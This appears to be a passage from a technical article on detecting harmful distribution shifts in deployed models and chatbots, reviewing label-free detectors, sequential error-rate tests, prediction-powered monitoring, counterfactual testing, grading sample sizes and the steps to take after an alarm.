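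Now suppose the traffic stays evenly split, but the bank raises its overdraft fee and nobody updates the document the chatbot quotes it from. If 5% of messages ask about the fee and the chatbot gets all of them wrong, the failure rate rises from 3.5% to about 8.3%. Customers still ask the same questions in the same words, so JSD is zero for any choice of bins, clusters or embeddings.

If X is the input and Y is the correct answer, the fee changed P(Y|X) but not P(X). *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which covers risk decisions whose outcomes arrive late, lists this as a kind of change that PSI, KL divergence and MMD cannot detect.

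The size of a change to the inputs doesn't show whether it harms the model either. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the simplest example: if a column of random noise shifts, a test on that column will detect it, but the model's performance should not suffer. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) took a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on images in which they had blurred the digits, drawn zigzags over them or moved them within the frame. Moving the digits was the only change that consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerance of ten percentage points, although it is arguably the one that would trouble a person least.

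### Why unlabelled inputs cannot reveal the error rate

A method that estimates the current error rate from old labelled data and new unlabelled inputs would receive the same data whether or not the bank had changed its fee. It would therefore give the same estimate in both cases and be wrong in at least one.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that an arbitrary classifier's error rate after a shift can be worked out only if the old data, the new inputs and some assumption about the shift together leave a single possible P(Y|X). Collecting more inputs doesn't help, because a larger unlabelled sample gives a more precise estimate of P(X) but cannot show which of the possible labelling rules produced the data (*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, 2026).

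Two assumptions about a shift are common. One is covariate shift, where P(Y|X) stays fixed, which justifies reweighting an evaluation set to match traffic. The other is label shift, where only the mix of classes changes, as black box shift detection assumes. Garg and colleagues show that the two assumptions can imply different error rates for the same data, as in this invented example.

A fraud screen flags every message that contains a certain phrase. At first, 10% of messages are fraudulent, and the phrase occurs in 80% of those and 10% of the rest, so the screen flags 17% of all messages and misclassifies 11%. Later, the phrase appears in 31% of messages.

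- Under label shift, fraud must have risen to 30% of messages, and the screen misclassifies 13%.
- Under covariate shift, 53% of flagged messages are legitimate, as before, and the screen misclassifies 18%.

Nothing in the unlabelled messages shows which figure is right.

Estimates that rely on such assumptions can still be useful. Garg and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold so that the share of old labelled inputs below it equals the model's error rate on those inputs. The share of new inputs below the same threshold then estimates the new error rate. In their tests on images and text, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. But if a fee changes and a chatbot keeps quoting the old one, its confidence stays the same, so the estimate would not change.

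### How shifts in real prompts affected small language models

Seegmiller and Preum also studied how the shifts they measured in WildChat affected the quality of models' replies. They named their framework LENS and published it in April 2026. It works as follows:

1. Divide about 479,000 English prompts by time (12 equal periods), by user group (eight groups, according to when people first used the service and how much) or by place (nine cities and states).
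2. Fine-tune a small open model on prompts from one part of the log, with the OpenAI models' replies as the answers to imitate.
3. Fine-tune a rival on prompts from the same part of the log as the test prompts. For shifts over time, the rival's training data cover every period up to and including the test period.
4. Have both models answer 100 test prompts that neither trained on, and ask GPT-4o which reply is better. The loss rate is the share of comparisons that the rival wins.

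They tested 192 combinations of training and test data: 64 over time, 56 between user groups and 72 between places. Using three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, they trained 81 models on shifted data and made 57,600 comparisons. They also measured each shift in four ways.

| | Time | User group | Place | Random samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival wins (loss rate) | 44% | 87% | 88% | – |
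| Model trained on shifted data wins | 37% | 2% | 1% | – |
| Tie | 16% | 9% | 9% | – |
| MAUVE (lower means more shift) | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Δ-score (lower means more shift) | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| BLEU (lower means more shift) | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Perplexity (higher means more shift) | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.019 | 0.009 |

MAUVE compares clusters of embeddings. The Δ-score estimates how often a new prompt is at least as typical of the old prompts as an old prompt is. BLEU measures shared wording, and perplexity measures how badly the fine-tuned model predicts the new prompts. (The published win, loss and tie rates add up to only 97–98%.)

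Seegmiller and Preum conclude from an average loss rate of 73% that even moderate shifts go with large drops in performance. The loss rate measures how often GPT-4o judged the model's reply to be the worse of two. It isn't an error rate, because both replies could have been acceptable or both wrong. The comparison also shows how much a model would gain from training on the new data, not whether it handles new prompts worse than old ones.

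The loss rate also needs a baseline. If 16% of comparisons are ties, two equally good models each lose about 42%. A loss rate of 44% over time, against a win rate of 37%, is therefore a modest disadvantage. The overlap between the rival's training data and the older model's probably helped keep the disadvantage small.

The results for user groups and places are far more lopsided. Better replies in some groups' data can't explain this, because every group supplied training data in some comparisons and test prompts in others, so that advantage would average out. Near-duplicate prompts may explain part of the gap. Seegmiller and Preum found that heavy users often send variations on one template, but removed only exact duplicates, so some of the competing models may have been trained on near-copies of the test prompts.

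MAUVE tracked the loss rate fairly well within each kind of shift. As the gap between training and test periods grew, MAUVE fell and the loss rate tended to rise. California and Tokyo had unusually similar prompts, with a MAUVE of 0.54. The model trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of its comparisons on California's, compared with an average of 88% for shifts between places.

None of the four measures predicted loss across different kinds of shift. User groups were less shifted than time periods by all four measures, yet their loss rate was twice as high. By perplexity, they were less shifted than random samples. An operator who estimated loss from MAUVE based on past drift would therefore have badly underestimated the loss from a new group of users.

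These were small models, each fine-tuned on at most about 10,000 prompts. The results are most relevant to a company that tunes a small model for its own customers, and they provide little evidence about how well a large general-purpose model performs for new users.

### Tracking the failure rate with labels

If someone can supply correct answers, the operator can test for harm directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas do this in three steps:

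1. Estimate the error rate on labelled data from before deployment, and take an upper confidence limit. With 1,000 items, this was about 2.5 percentage points above the estimate in their simulation.
2. After each new labelled item, compute a lower confidence limit for the average error rate since deployment. This limit has to hold at all times at once, as in a betting test, so that repeated checks don't add false alarms.
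3. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance.

The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen level for any kind of shift. The labelled items must be independent, but their distribution can keep changing.

A long record of good performance delays the alarm, as it does in a betting test that starts too early. If a model fails on 2% of its first 10,000 inputs and 12% thereafter, and the tolerated increase is five percentage points, its average failure rate passes 7% only after another 10,000 inputs. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe the same remedy, starting a new test at every step, which weakens the guarantee in the same way.

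The bigger obstacle is getting the labels needed to measure the model's accuracy. A lender waits months to learn whether a borrower has defaulted, and a chatbot operator may never learn whether a reply was right unless someone checks it.

### Label-free tests and their assumptions

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues at J.P. Morgan, 2024) replaces the labels with a second model that predicts the first model's errors. The method uses old labelled data to find a cut-off for predicted error above which most inputs have large actual errors. It then raises an alarm if the share of inputs above the cut-off rises significantly.

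The false-alarm guarantee holds only if the second model wrongly flags inputs no more often in deployment than in the old data. Checking this requires labels. The method would also miss the change in the overdraft fee, because the same questions would get the same predicted errors.

They tested it on US census data, with models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained one model per state on 2014 data and used each model in the other states from 2014 to 2018. The test detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 1% of harmful shifts. They counted any rise in error as harmful, however small, so missing half of the harmful shifts may be less serious than it sounds.

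Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, look for disagreement instead, an idea related to Rejectron's search for rival classifiers. Their method is called D3M:

1. Train a classifier whose last layer gives a distribution over possible predictions.
2. Draw many samples of familiar inputs that the classifier did not train on. For each sample, generate many alternative sets of predictions, and record the largest share of inputs on which any set differs from the main predictions.
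3. In use, calculate the same figure for a sample of new inputs. Raise an alarm if it exceeds, say, 90% of the recorded values.

The monitor doesn't need the training data after deployment, which helps hospitals that can't keep patient records on every device. The table gives detection rates for shifts that reduced accuracy, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%. The ± figures are standard deviations over ten runs, in percentage points.

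| Data | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease records from different hospitals | 38% ± 19 | 25% ± 28 | 69% ± 33 |
| Photographs from a re-collected test set | 40% ± 10 | 45% ± 10 | 74% ± 12 |
| Tissue slides from different hospitals | 89% ± 20 | 93% ± 5 | 99% ± 2 |

On the heart-disease records, results varied so much between runs that two hospitals using the same method could have very different chances of detecting the shift. Detectron, an older disagreement test that needs the training data and further training during use, detected 82% of these shifts with 50 inputs, and its results varied much less between runs.

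D3M distinguished harmful from harmless shifts in a large set of hospital records. A model trained on admissions before 2018 to predict death within 14 days lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. A model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 got worse as the share of patients outside that age range grew, and D3M detected the decline.

Such results depend on disagreement rising where accuracy falls, and on careful tuning. Nguyen and colleagues warn that setting one parameter too high can make the monitor flag everything. D3M also requires a fixed list of classes, which a chatbot's replies don't have.

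### Combining a few human grades with many machine grades

A language model can grade thousands of replies cheaply, but its mistakes bias the measured failure rate. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, correct that bias with a small human-labelled sample. In its simplest form, the estimate is

(machine-graded failure rate on the large sample) + (human-graded rate − machine-graded rate on the small sample)

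Suppose a machine grader marks 3% of 1,500 replies as failures. On another 100 replies, it marks 2% as failures and people mark 5%. The estimated failure rate is 3% + (5% − 2%), or 6%.

The estimate is unbiased even if the machine grader is bad, because current human grades correct it. A bad grader only makes the estimate noisier, so Zhang and colleagues weight its grades by how well they have matched the human grades so far. They then apply Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to the estimates. The guarantee requires no assumption about the machine grader, but people must correctly grade a random sample of current traffic.

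In one test, a small language model answered multiple-choice and similar questions, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled questions at each step. Harder questions began at step 200, and the true error rate passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for the labelled questions alone. With GPT-4.1 as the labelling model, the alarm came at about step 450.

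The combined method saved only about 30 labels in the main test and 80 with the best labelling model. In a similar test on images, it raised an alarm at step 760, compared with step 800 for labels alone, while a label-free test raised none. Zhang and colleagues usually allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run, and a stricter limit would have delayed the alarms.

### Reproducing the shift on old labelled data

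Sometimes the inputs only appear to have changed. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, use the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening might fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It might also fall because software failed to match users to their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros.

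They compared ways of estimating the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of departing subscribers the model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. The table gives each method's average error.

| What changed | Assume no change | Assume people changed | Assume a recording fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Matching failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
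| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Assuming the wrong cause was worse than ignoring the shift. Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce both causes, data faults and population change, in old data with known outcomes. They damage the old records in the way the faults damage the new ones, reweight them to match the current population, and score the model's predictions. To estimate how much repairing one fault would help, they repeat the test without that fault.

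This method requires logs that show each fault and old data that cover the current population. It also assumes that customers who match on the variables used for weighting still behave as before. When values were missing from the subscriber data, the method's average error in F1 was 0.068, compared with 0.099 for reweighting alone and 0.112 for assuming no change.

In a simulated 12-week deployment, the size of a fault was a poor guide to its harm. In week 6, user profiles were missing from a substantial share of records, but restoring them would have improved performance very little. A changed payment code did more harm. In week 12, replacing out-of-date listening data would have lowered the F1 score.

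The method missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the rate of departures nearly doubled. The outcomes that would have revealed the drop arrived only after 37 days, and its cause isn't known.

The experiments used only artificial faults and tabular data. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to replay graded conversations with the same fault introduced, such as a search tool that returns no documents, and grade the new replies.

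### What 200 graded prompts can detect

Few monitoring methods have been tested in live systems. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Only nine tested it in live production, and 45 reported no formal evaluation. Grading a random sample of the model's replies requires fewer assumptions than most alternatives.

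Suppose a chatbot normally fails on 2% of prompts and the operator wants to know whether the rate has risen to 6%. Graders check its responses to 200 randomly chosen prompts, and the operator treats nine or more failures as evidence of harm.

| True failure rate | Expected failures in 200 | Chance of nine or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 2% |
| 3% | 6 | 15% |
| 6% | 12 | 85% |

The sample is large enough to detect a tripling of the failure rate but will usually miss a rise of one percentage point. Grading the sample takes ten hours at three minutes per prompt.

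These figures treat the 2% failure rate as exact. If it came from six failures among 300 test items, the true rate could be from about 0.7% to 4.3%. At a true rate of 4%, a sample would contain nine or more failures about 40% of the time even if nothing had changed. If strict graders wrongly fail 1% of good replies, a true rate of 2% looks like 3%, and the false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 15%. The same graders should therefore also grade a sample from before the shift, ideally without knowing which replies are new.

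A random sample is also inefficient when the harm falls on a small group. Suppose 2% of traffic is now inheritance questions and the chatbot fails 20% of them. The overall failure rate rises only to about 2.4%, and 200 random prompts have a 5% chance of containing at least nine failures. Grading 50 inheritance questions instead, with an alarm at four or more failures, keeps the false-alarm rate at about 2% and gives an over 99% chance of detecting a 20% failure rate. A divergence alarm is mainly useful because it can show the operator which prompts to grade.

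Some grading has to continue even when no alarm has fired, because a change like the new overdraft fee never triggers one. False alarms also add up when graded samples are tested every week, so regular grading needs a sequential test.

### What to do after an alarm

It makes sense to start with the cheapest checks and change the model last:

1. **Rule out pipeline faults.** The operator runs some old prompts through the current monitor. If their labels or embeddings differ from the stored ones, the monitor has changed. Other causes to check are duplicated logs, missing documents and one client resending the same job. Retraining on faulty data could build the fault into the model.
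2. **Locate the changed group.** The bins that contribute most to JSD are a good place to start, as are the prompts that a classifier most confidently assigns to the new window. Splitting traffic by client, joining date and language can show who sent them.
3. **Grade a sample.** Most of the grading should go to the changed group, with a smaller random sample from the rest of the traffic in case the harm lies elsewhere.
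4. **Choose a response.** If the group is new but its failure rate is acceptable, the operator adds test items for it and leaves the model alone. If the failures are serious, the operator can block that use or pass those requests to staff. Retraining is worth the cost when failures are frequent and there are enough good examples to learn from.

Many failures have simpler remedies than retraining. Correcting the document would fix the outdated overdraft fee, and going back to the previous version may be enough to fix a fault introduced by a software update. A company that rents its model may not be able to retrain it.

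When a single failure could do serious damage, the operator should act to prevent harm before checking how well the model handles the new inputs. For example, if a chatbot that can move money starts receiving an unfamiliar kind of transfer request, the operator should block those transfers first and then grade the chatbot's replies. Naveed and colleagues found that monitoring tools largely automate detection but leave much of the investigation and response to staff.

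Once evaluators have tested the new group, the operator should add its prompts to the monitor's reference. Otherwise the same group will set off the alarm every week, and staff may start to ignore it.
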